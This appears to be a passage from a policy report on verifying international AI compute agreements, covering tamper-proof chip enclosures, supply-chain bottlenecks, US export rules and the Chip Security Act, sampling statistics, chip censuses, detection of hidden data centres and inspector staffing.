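Enclosures have a longer history in other fields. IBM and Private Machines sell small cryptographic devices with the highest American certification for physical security. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, although researchers have broken an older IBM one. These products don't have to cope with an accelerator's size or heat. An experimental enclosure that uses radio waves to detect intrusion has detected metal probes, but its developers had not tested it with probes made of other materials when Petrie and Aarne wrote. The company TamperSec is working on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators.

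Baker and colleagues expect that owners can get round attached devices for now, and they list the research still needed. Taps mainly need suitable hardware, a method for proving that recorded traffic matches a declared program, and small clusters that both sides can guard while they analyse the records. Sensors need better models of how much power a given job should use, and tests that detect code or data designed to fool the rerun. Researchers also need tamper-proof server enclosures. Most of these problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

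Petrie and Aarne propose a programme to combine a tamper-evident enclosure with a new network card and software that checks workloads automatically. They hope to have the enclosure within one to three years. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to between 40 and 90 person-years, or more for sophisticated checks, and they put the budget at $10 million to $100 million. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms of all kinds.

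## Using supply-chain bottlenecks to make new chips compliant

Technicians have to keep retrofitting chips as long as factories make new ones without the governance feature. A government or treaty body can end that need by setting conditions on the few companies through which nearly every advanced accelerator passes. A feature that only Nvidia offers can't get much beyond 60% coverage, but a rule that applies to the factories or the memory makers could reach almost all new computing power outside China.

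### The route of an accelerator

Chip designers such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their designs to a factory, which prints them on silicon wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Ansari cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips below 14 nanometres.

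SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant joins the memory to the processor. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS that has no current rival at comparable scale or yield. Companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Super Micro then build the packaged accelerators into servers. Of the stages after design, this assembly is the least concentrated. Design is fairly concentrated, since Nvidia alone sells about three fifths of new computing power.

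Suppliers cannot expand quickly, as TSMC's long build-up for Feynman and Nvidia's multi-year memory contracts show. The resulting scarcity makes a mandate easier to enforce, because a supplier with a queue of customers loses little by refusing a non-compliant design. It also limits stockpiling, because factories that are already full cannot make many more unmodified chips, even if buyers hear of the deadline a year ahead.

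No single government has authority over the whole supply chain. The United States can regulate much of it indirectly because its export rules cover some foreign products made with American technology. A treaty body would need at least the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to take part.

### What each stage could require

The timings in this table are rough judgements based on the lead times for dies, boards and firmware given earlier.

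| Stage | Possible requirement | When new shipments would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | An independent check before tape-out | With the next new design, in one to three years | The factory might print something else |
| Lithography | Machines and servicing only for registered factories that accept inspectors | Years for new machines, sooner through servicing | Acts on whole factories, not on single designs |
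| Processor manufacture | Masks and wafers only for certified designs | With the next new design | Someone may disguise an accelerator as another chip |
| Memory | HBM only for certified designs | Within months, if compliant designs exist | Misses accelerators that use other memory |
| Packaging and final test | Installation of a key, firmware or chiplet, and a test that it works | Months for keys and firmware, longer for a chiplet | A chiplet needs space and a connection in the package |
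| Server assembly | A board part or enclosure, and registration before shipment | Months | More factories to watch, and parts that owners can remove |

A check on the design and a check at the factory work best together. A laboratory could confirm from the design files that the governance feature is present and properly connected, then sign a hash of the approved version. The factory would then refuse to make masks from any file with a different hash.

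A requirement affects what buyers receive sooner if it applies at a later stage of production. A registration rule can apply to the next server that leaves the assembly line, but a design rule cannot change a chip that has already passed tape-out. It would therefore make sense for a programme to begin with registration, then add firmware at final test, then a part on the board, and require new silicon once designers have had time to produce it. Withholding memory before anyone could have designed compliant chips would halt production.

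The authority also has to define which chips count. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest starting from 3A090, the American export category for AI chips. Companies found legal ways around its first version, but after the US government revised it in October 2023, smuggling largely replaced these legal workarounds. Aarne and Petrie expect that consumer graphics cards could be exempt, and that governments would have to renegotiate the thresholds as chips improve.

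Bottlenecks let inspectors check one company's records against another's. Suppose each accelerator uses eight memory stacks and memory makers deliver eight million stacks in a quarter. Packaging plants can turn these into at most a million accelerators. If the register lists 970,000, inspectors must find out what happened to the other 30,000. Faulty packages might account for all of them, but inspectors need to see the scrap, because 30,000 working chips would be almost twice as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

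A secret factory is a smaller worry. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that one capable of making frontier accelerators would be too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to hold for some years. Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues, who consider the technology for monitoring new factory construction ready.

### Overseeing production of the guarantee processor

Certifying a design does little good if someone alters it during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie describe how rival states could watch the production of a guarantee processor.

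Engineers would lock the factory's equipment to the approved design as far as possible, so that changes require permission from a representative of the international body. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would keep a person on site. Staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies. An organisation other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to laboratories at random. The chips would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.

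Inspectors would then take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, for much harsher tests. They would feed each device malformed inputs, break into it to see whether it disables itself, and image some of the chips in detail to compare them with the design. Customers would receive a random mix of devices, so an attacker who corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it. Independent researchers could also get random samples to attack.

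An attacker would have to defeat several separate checks to get a compromised chip through this process. Aarne and Petrie think that even an imperfect version would probably make production harder to attack than devices in the field. Their view rests on reasoning, since nobody has run such a system. They recommend publishing the procedures and paying teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat them.

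How intrusive the oversight is depends on where the guarantee processor sits. If it is a separate chip, one small production line may be enough to supply everyone, and foreign inspectors can stay there. If it is a block on the accelerator's own die, the inspectors need the same access to TSMC's most advanced factories. A shared die makes the feature much harder to leave out (see the section on new designs), but it exposes far more trade secrets to inspectors.

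### What sampling one device in a thousand can catch

Let p be the share of devices that inspectors sample and n the number of compromised devices. Each compromised device escapes the sample with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of sampling at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of catching the batch is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same percentage and interpret it correctly, but their footnote mislabels the formula as the probability that *none* is sampled, which is 37%.

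| Compromised devices | None sampled | At least one sampled | At least one recognised, if tests miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 39.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 91.8% |

Sampling at this rate works well against a state that wants a secret training cluster, because such a cluster needs thousands of altered chips. But it offers little protection against model theft, which may require only one altered device, because a single device has a 0.1% chance of being sampled.

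To catch a batch of 100 with 95% probability, inspectors would have to sample about 3% of production. If factories make 10 million accelerators a year at $30,000 each and testing destroys each sampled chip, sampling one in a thousand would use up 10,000 chips worth $300 million. Sampling 3% would use up nearly $9 billion worth.

Aarne and Petrie suggest imaging only some of the sampled chips to save money. If inspectors image a tenth of them, the effective sampling rate for flaws that show up only in images falls to one in 10,000. The chance of catching at least one of 5,000 compromised devices then drops from 99% to 39%.

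### Export rules that already apply to factories

US law includes something like a compliance check at the factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packaging companies extra procedures to determine whether a chip falls under export controls. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled unless it can show otherwise.

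A chip manufacturer that knows only its immediate customer may not know who will use the chips. For example, investigators were examining how chips made by TSMC had ended up inside Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, according to a list of endorsements from FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls.

The bureau tightened the procedures in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), factories and packagers now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". A designer can be authorised only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of listed countries, so an Israeli designer, for example, must be approved instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that factories have fewer ways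 to rebut the presumption that a chip is controlled.

이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the US aims to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries. The article also reports concern about the effect on Samsung's contract chip factories and Korean packaging companies.

Under the rule, a chip's treatment depends on who designed it, not on whether it contains a governance feature. The government could change this by making a designer's approval depend on including such a feature. That change could come quickly, because the bureau filed the November rule on the 16th and it took effect on the 19th, with public comments accepted afterward until January. The legal requirement would then be in place long before chips with the feature were ready.

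Ordinary export licences can carry conditions as well. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue. A licence could likewise require a technical feature. But an administration can also give up controls in exchange for revenue, as this one did, so licences are a poor basis for a verification programme that must last for years.

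### The Chip Security Act

Congress may replace part of this discretion with a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The dates below come from Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the bill that its Republican co-sponsor offered in the House in June. They assume that the Act becomes law on 31 December 2026.

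| Time limit | Latest date | Duty or power |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Late July 2027 | Commerce Department reports which mechanisms it will propose |
| 270 days | Late September 2027 | Department publishes draft regulations |
| One year | End of 2027 | Final rule, and mechanisms required for covered exports |
| Two years | End of 2028 | First assessment of stronger mechanisms |
| Two years after that assessment | End of 2030 | Department may require the stronger mechanisms |

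The mechanism does not have to be in the chip. The department could accept site audits, statements from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks based on signal delay. An earlier draft (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required a mechanism that permits location verification. The 2026 text drops that requirement and limits the department to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law.

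Several other provisions limit the Act's usefulness for wider verification. The Act does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or functions such as kill switches. It exempts companies that manufacture chips without designing them, such as TSMC, so the duty falls on designers and exporters. It also excludes every chip in the United States. If buyers in each country kept their past shares of new computing power, the Act would cover less than a fifth of it.

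The requirement applies to a chip already sold only when someone exports it, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. An accelerator that has been in a Malaysian data centre since 2024 needs no mechanism while its owner keeps it there, but it would need one on resale. The department could still verify and record who owns an exported chip and where it is, so the Act would help to locate older exports without requiring their owners to add anything.

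*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the time limits are too long and that "periodic" audits give owners a chance to hide evidence. Rehman says they have no legal experience, but the second objection is sound because, as in nuclear inspections, an audit that the owner can predict is weak evidence. The time limits are maximums, so the department could act sooner.

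In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that tracking is untested and potentially infeasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The objection has some merit for location checks at scale, since researchers have demonstrated the method on only small numbers of chips, but little for the Act as a whole, because companies have carried out audits and inventories for decades. Nvidia has also decided to make some foreign cloud companies use its tracking tool, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. However, nobody has yet shown that the tool works when a chip's owner tries to fool it.

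The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 0, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. The Senate then included it and two other export-control measures in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November. At the start of December the House and Senate were still negotiating the final defence bill, and the wording they agree on may differ from Huizenga's.

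Leaders of both parties favoured new limits on chip exports, but Congress could still drop them, as it dropped a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the final defence bill a year earlier. If it does, the Democrats who take control of both chambers in January could revive the limits.

### Chinese production outside the bottlenecks

Neither American law nor an agreement among TSMC's customers can make Huawei add a feature to chips that Chinese factories produce. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The opinion piece, by a former congressman who opposes the new controls, gives no source for the figure.

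Converting the figure into computing power requires an assumption about each chip. An action alert from FDD Action (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former American official, who put the best American chips at about five times the power of Huawei's best. A Blackwell counts as about 2.6 H100-equivalents, which would make Huawei's best chip worth about half an H100:

572,000 × 0.5 ≈ 0.3 million H100-equivalents

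If the world's stock was on course to triple from 20 million during 2026, it grew by about 15 million in the first half of the year. Huawei's share of the new computing power would be 2%, or nearly 4% if each of its chips matched an H100. Both figures are close to the 3.4% recorded in late 2025. If other Chinese designers together sold as much as Huawei, the Chinese share would be between 4% and 8%.

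With shares of that size, 90% coverage is still achievable, though at 8% it would take more than four years. But Chinese production would still be a risk. Assuming, as before, that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips Huawei produced in those six months could together perform 10²⁵ operations in about nine hours. China therefore needs to be a party to any agreement that forbids training runs above a fixed size, while an agreement meant to stop anyone from gaining a lead could tolerate a small unverified producer for longer.

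China's chip supply chain also has a bottleneck, because Huawei depends on a small number of domestic factories, mainly those run by SMIC. If China participated, inspectors could apply the same checks there as at TSMC.

### Distrust and retaliation

Chinese buyers have reason to fear a feature that Americans designed, and American buyers would have reason to fear a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Such a flaw can be very hard to find in a finished design, and even harder to find in a physical enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states justify each design choice to one another, or design the parts together from the beginning. They could start from open projects such as OpenTitan, a published design for a security chip.

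If states can't work together that closely, two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then exploit a back door in its own processor without causing a mismatch. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the parts might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the *other* bloc's accelerators, which would give it good reason to make them strong.

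States could also respond to a mandate with their own restrictions. China refines far more rare earths than any other country, and it restricted their export in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States. Ansari points out that remote control over chips gives the producing states leverage that importing states will resist, and that engineering can't remove this objection. A mandate limited to verification, with no power to switch chips off, should meet less resistance.

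Buyers elsewhere may look for a supplier whose chips lack the feature. Townhall compares the proposals with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as exempt from those rules. The comparison is weaker as long as any serious rival to Nvidia needs TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and memory from one of three companies. It will become stronger if Huawei can produce enough chips to export in volume.

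### Whether concentration will last long enough

Based on the development and deployment times Ansari cites, the features most useful for a treaty would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest. He warns that by then advanced chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for anyone to impose them.

His evidence of concentration dates from 2023. The supply chain that Koopmanschap and Barten describe in 2026 is just as narrow, so concentration outside China has hardly declined since then.

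The evidence on China is mixed. Ansari cites one assessment that China's chip industry is generations behind in key areas and another that its newest chips approach recent Western designs. If Townhall's figures are right, Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year. But the amount of computing power added worldwide grew about 2.5-fold a year, so at that rate Huawei's chips must also become about 30% more powerful each year for the company to keep its share of new computing power.

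McGuire instead expected the American lead to grow, from five times to seventeen times by 2027. He made that projection by March 2026, before reports that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version of Rubin Ultra. If the projection relied on that chip, the lead may grow more slowly.

Suppose, less favourably, that Huawei doubles both its shipments and the performance of each chip every year, so that its output of computing power grows fourfold annually. If its share starts at 3% and everyone else's output grows 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's share would reach 10% in about 2.7 years, around the start of 2029. After that, a rule that binds only the other producers would cover less than 90% of new computing power.

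In that case the argument holds for features that need new silicon, because the next Nvidia architecture that could still include such changes is due around 2030, after the share has passed 10%. The argument does not hold for registration, firmware or parts on the board, which suppliers could add within months. If Huawei only keeps its present share, concentration should last long enough for new silicon as well. The available figures fit this outcome better than rapid erosion, but they cover only a few years, and some come from people arguing for or against controls.

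Strict controls might speed up the erosion. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very harsh controls push the rival to develop its own technology, while lax ones let it keep evading them. Huizenga's amendment carries a related risk because it lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and export powers have failed to deal with enough foreign chips outside the Act. Growth in Chinese output could therefore weaken the obligation on American chips too.

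### Chips that have already left the factory

Requiring chips to comply before they leave the factory raises the compliant share of new chips but doesn't change those already in data centres. Suppliers can press owners to retrofit installed chips by withholding new accelerators, spare parts or support until they agree. However, owners who have enough chips can refuse, and if they agree, technicians still have to do the work.

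The law can restrict how owners use older chips without changing the hardware. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre may need a new authorisation if it starts to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, even on chips it installed earlier (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The government has to rely on the data centre's customer records to enforce the limit, because the rule adds no new way to verify through the chips themselves who uses them.

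Conditions on future production will not alter chips that have already been smuggled. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, 28 times as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

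## What to do with chips that stay unmodified

Smugglers and some lawful owners will not bring their chips in for a retrofit. Some chips are missing from every declaration because the owner forgot them or a government told the owner to leave them out. Others are at known sites that foreign technicians may not enter. Epoch AI, for example, lists the US national laboratories among the owners of large GPU clusters. Still others are in accessible data centres, but no retrofit works on them. Firmware can't give a signing key to an accelerator that can't store one securely, and nobody is likely to design a monitoring board for a model with only a few thousand units left.

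A verifier can monitor, switch off or scrap unmodified chips only if it knows about them, so it must first find and count them.

### Unknown owners and hidden chips

Epoch AI could not identify the companies that own 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips in the count cited earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners. They add that Epoch had identified the facilities that house 15% of the total. These figures need some correction.

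The figure of 20 million appears to count H100-equivalents rather than chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The error barely affects the earlier estimates of installation work, because the number of physical accelerators is similar.

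The 15% figure is out of date. It seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites with 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. If the global stock kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, it had passed 40 million H100-equivalents by that month, and more than 20 million of them were at sites that Epoch had not mapped.

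Few of the chips in Epoch AI's "other" category are likely to be hidden. Their owners include government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own machines, and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which had 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That remainder is within the margin of error. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had inflated the "other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents by failing to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips.

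Knowing who owns a chip, however, doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI doesn't track individual chips. It infers ownership from company accounts and analysts' estimates, such as one that Microsoft provides about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If a lawful buyer resells a chip to a smuggler, Epoch's count still includes the chip, possibly under the wrong owner.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best available figure for chips that somebody is actively hiding. It estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is between 1.4% and 8% of the world's stock at the time, and about 3% at the median. The estimate does not cover chips that a government obtained lawfully and then left out of its declarations.

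### The census and the register

Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. Chipmakers would report the serial number, model, shipping date and buyer of every accelerator. The first buyer is often a server assembler, so the census has to follow each chip through assemblers and resellers to a data centre. Owners separately declare what they hold. The verifier then compares the lists and asks about each chip that was sold but not declared, which may be in a warehouse, a scrapyard or the wrong country.

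Investigators can also compare the customs records of importing and exporting countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such a gap helps investigators choose which trade route to examine, but it doesn't identify particular chips.

Aarne and Petrie expect the census to cover a very high share of chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of them and already keep records for export controls. Epoch's data support this, showing that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. The harder problem is that a government can order companies in its jurisdiction to falsify their records. Nvidia's sales records are a useful check on Chinese buyers because Beijing doesn't control them, but they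 don't help with chips that Huawei sells to those buyers, since Beijing has jurisdiction over both sides of the sale.

The census produces a register that lists each chip's serial number, owner and site. Owners then have to report every sale, move and breakage. Scher and Thiergart rate such a register as highly feasible within a year. Aarne and Petrie would set the performance threshold for registration low, because listing a chip costs little and makes it much easier to extend oversight if weaker chips prove more dangerous than expected.

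### Moving chips into fewer places

Inspectors know from registration where to go, but they can't watch every university basement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a strict treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

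Large data centres could keep their chips on site, because inspectors could turn the centres into monitored facilities. Smaller owners would have to send their chips away, but Scher and Thiergart point out that these owners could keep legal title and use the chips remotely, as cloud customers do now.

A calculation shows what the limit of 16 achieves. Assume, as before, that an H100 could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and gets a third of that in real training. In a year it performs about 10²² operations:

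⅓ × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 10²²

Sixteen of these chips would take about six years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. But they would pass the 10²² level, above which the draft requires monitoring, in about three weeks, and its separate 10²³ limit for post-training (further training of a finished model) in about seven months. The limit on chip numbers makes the largest violations slow, but it doesn't enforce the lower thresholds. Six such groups working together over the internet could reach 10²⁴ in a year, if distributed training works well enough.

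Concentration also has drawbacks. The receiving sites need spare floor space and electricity, both of which are scarce, and a state that hosts many other countries' chips could seize them.

### Inspection, then retrofit, power-off or destruction

Aarne and Petrie propose random visits to registered chips that lack the governance feature. Inspectors would confirm that the registered owner still has the chip and has not added it to a powerful unregistered cluster. They would also inspect data centres at random to look for unregistered clusters. If this oversight worked badly, the parties could lower the size limit for clusters of unmodified chips.

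Inspectors would then sort the chips. Those with years of service left should be retrofitted if a suitable device or firmware exists for them. Aarne and Petrie hope to recall and modify only "some fraction" of the old chips, so the programme needs a plan for the rest.

One option is verified power-off, which Koopmanschap and Barten propose as a fallback. Checking that a chip stays off is much easier than judging what a working chip computes. At a large working site, a small error in the power readings could hide thousands of chips, as calculated earlier. A closed site has no legitimate load, so the roughly 100 kilowatts drawn by even 100 running chips would stand out. If all the chips are in one facility, the operator can cut their power from a single point.

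Switching chips off suits those that are waiting for a retrofit, because it does no damage. But it gives little protection against a state that openly leaves the agreement, since the state can switch the undamaged chips back on. Inspectors could slow this down by removing the power supplies and storing them in another country.

Destruction is permanent, so it makes sense for chips that no device will ever fit and for parties that fear another party will suddenly leave the agreement. Inspectors would check serial numbers against the register and watch the chips being shredded. But owners who expect to lose their hardware have a strong reason not to declare it. Governments should therefore settle compensation before the census starts, perhaps by letting owners exchange old chips for compliant new ones.

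### How small a site can escape detection

The census will miss some chips, and investigators will then have to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt data centre stands out by its cooling equipment. It fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

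The table combines their descriptions with the speed assumed above.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling seen from outside | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3.5 days | 5 weeks | 9.5 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like a hospital's | 5 weeks | 11 months | 95 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 11 months | 9.5 years | 950 years |

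Whether satellites are good enough depends on the treaty's threshold. A site too small for them to spot would need most of a decade to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations per run. But the MIRI draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ operations, and 100 chips in a 12-metre shipping container could exceed that limit within a year.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes mainly from a classifier built by one researcher, Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and suggest that searching for data centres may work if the sites that matter hold more than 50,000 chips. Both estimates rely on public research, so intelligence agencies may do better.

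These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a state could conceal a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, for example by disguising its cooling. Electricity records would be of limited help in finding it, because other businesses also draw constant power, including the 137 cryptocurrency mines the US government has identified, some as large as 500 megawatts. Hiding old chips does have one disadvantage, which is that newer chips provide more computing power for the same electricity, while a hall full of H100s will need as much power in 2030 as it does now.

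### What a small remainder could compute

If 1% of the roughly 60 million H100-equivalents expected at the end of 2026 escaped every measure, 600,000 would be left. If 5% did, 3 million would be left. At about 10²² operations a year each, the smaller group could perform 6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year and the larger group 3 × 10²⁸. Both totals exceed the training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list for four proposed agreements: 10²⁴ operations in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in two more.

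| Prohibited above | H100-equivalents needed for one run in a year | Runs a year with 1% | Runs a year with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 100 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,000 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 100,000 | 6 | 30 |

So 99% coverage would not rule out a violation under any of these agreements. The numbers are upper limits, because they assume that one party controls all the unmodified chips and can make them work together. Six hundred thousand chips would let a single government run a programme that breaks a treaty, but they are far less dangerous scattered among thousands of small firms. Finding out who holds the last few per cent therefore matters more than reducing it from 5% to 4%. The smuggled chips deserve the most attention, since many may be within reach of a single state.

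### Inspectors in place of new hardware

If governments wanted an agreement soon, they could start with inspectors instead of on-chip mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas in late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought on-chip mechanisms secure enough for the job were at least two years away. Scher and colleagues also plan to give inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, then use tamper-resistant mechanisms to reduce the number of visits.

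Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also find that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Their examples are agreements to pool resources or, with political limitations, to share knowledge and chips. But they judge that nobody could verify rules on what data centres compute if the rules took effect today, and that five years of serious effort would probably make this possible.

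An inspector can see where a chip is, whether it is on and which cables connect it to others. That is enough for a register, verified power-off and limits on the links between groups of chips, but not to tell which model a working chip is training. To check that, inspectors would need to rerun declared work or use confidential computing, and neither is ready to withstand a hostile state.

Secrecy limits even the simpler checks. Harack and colleagues note that the access needed to prove compliance may also reveal military or commercial secrets, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their draft could leak sensitive information. Governments could reduce the problem by keeping AI chips away from other secret equipment. For armed forces, Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres built in containers, which inspectors could examine before the owner moves them to an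 undisclosed location under continued monitoring. They also doubt that inspectors and interviews are reliable enough to support an agreement on their own, though states can set up such schemes comparatively quickly.

Staffing depends mostly on the number of sites. Suppose that two rival blocs each keep one inspector at every site at all hours, and that each inspector works 1,800 hours a year:

8,760 hours ÷ 1,800 ≈ 4.9 people per post, or about 10 per site

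The 86 sites that Epoch has mapped would need about 840 inspectors, and two large governments could train that many within a year or two. A thousand sites would need almost 10,000 inspectors, all of whom would have to understand data-centre hardware well enough to notice when an operator is deceiving them. Concentrating the chips at fewer sites therefore makes inspection easier to staff as well as more thorough. Cameras could replace some of the permanent posts, but responses would be slower.

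### Whether old chips become more dangerous

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their 10²⁴ limit to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that treaty thresholds will have to fall over time, and that the first part of enforcement to fail will be finding hidden chips.

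Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for some dangerous capability falls by two thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train now would take about 10²⁴ in two years. Training it in five weeks would then require about 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, and the site would shrink from one that satellites can usually spot to one that looks like a hospital. A hidden stock of 600,000 H100-equivalents could by then do as much toward that capability as 5.4 million could today, minus the share lost to chips that had broken down.

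Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms help everyone. Whoever has the most chips can use the same methods to train a stronger system and use it to defend against weaker ones. They think it is probably enough to govern the frontier as it moves, without defending a fixed limit forever. In the same example, if the total stock of chips triples every year, the hidden share falls from 1% to about 0.1% in two years.

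The reply is convincing if the fear is that one state will overtake the others. It is less convincing for a capability that does harm at a fixed level, such as help with designing a pathogen, unless defences improve at least as fast. It also assumes that the parties with the most chips keep training larger models. The MIRI draft forbids this, so a violator with hidden chips and better algorithms could move ahead of everyone who complied. Scher and colleagues partly address this by also restricting research that would make training more efficient, but inspectors can't verify that restriction by counting chips. An agreement that stops the training of larger models therefore needs a much more complete chip census than one that allows it, and inspectors have to keep searching for old chips until they wear out.

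## Building a verification timetable

Inspectors can start work quickly, but they can't tell what a working chip computes. A programme must rely on them until better hardware is in place, which could take from one to eight years, according to published estimates.

### Published estimates

| Estimate | What it covers | Duration | If work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, retrofits | A secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
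| Scher and Thiergart, new chips | Chips with stronger security, until they saturate the stock | 2–5 years | January 2029 to January 2032 |
| Petrie and Aarne | Integrated features in all leading designs, until older chips drop out of frontier development | 3.7–7.9 years | September 2030 to late 2034 |
| CNAS, with deployment time from Ansari | On-chip security from leading firms, then wide deployment | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to January 2035 |

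These figures are all expert judgements, since nobody has run such a programme. The last row is the sum of the 18 months to four years that CNAS allows for development and the four years for deployment that Ansari cites from the same report. That comes to 5.5 to 8 years, but Ansari gives the total as "6 to 8+ years" without explaining the difference.

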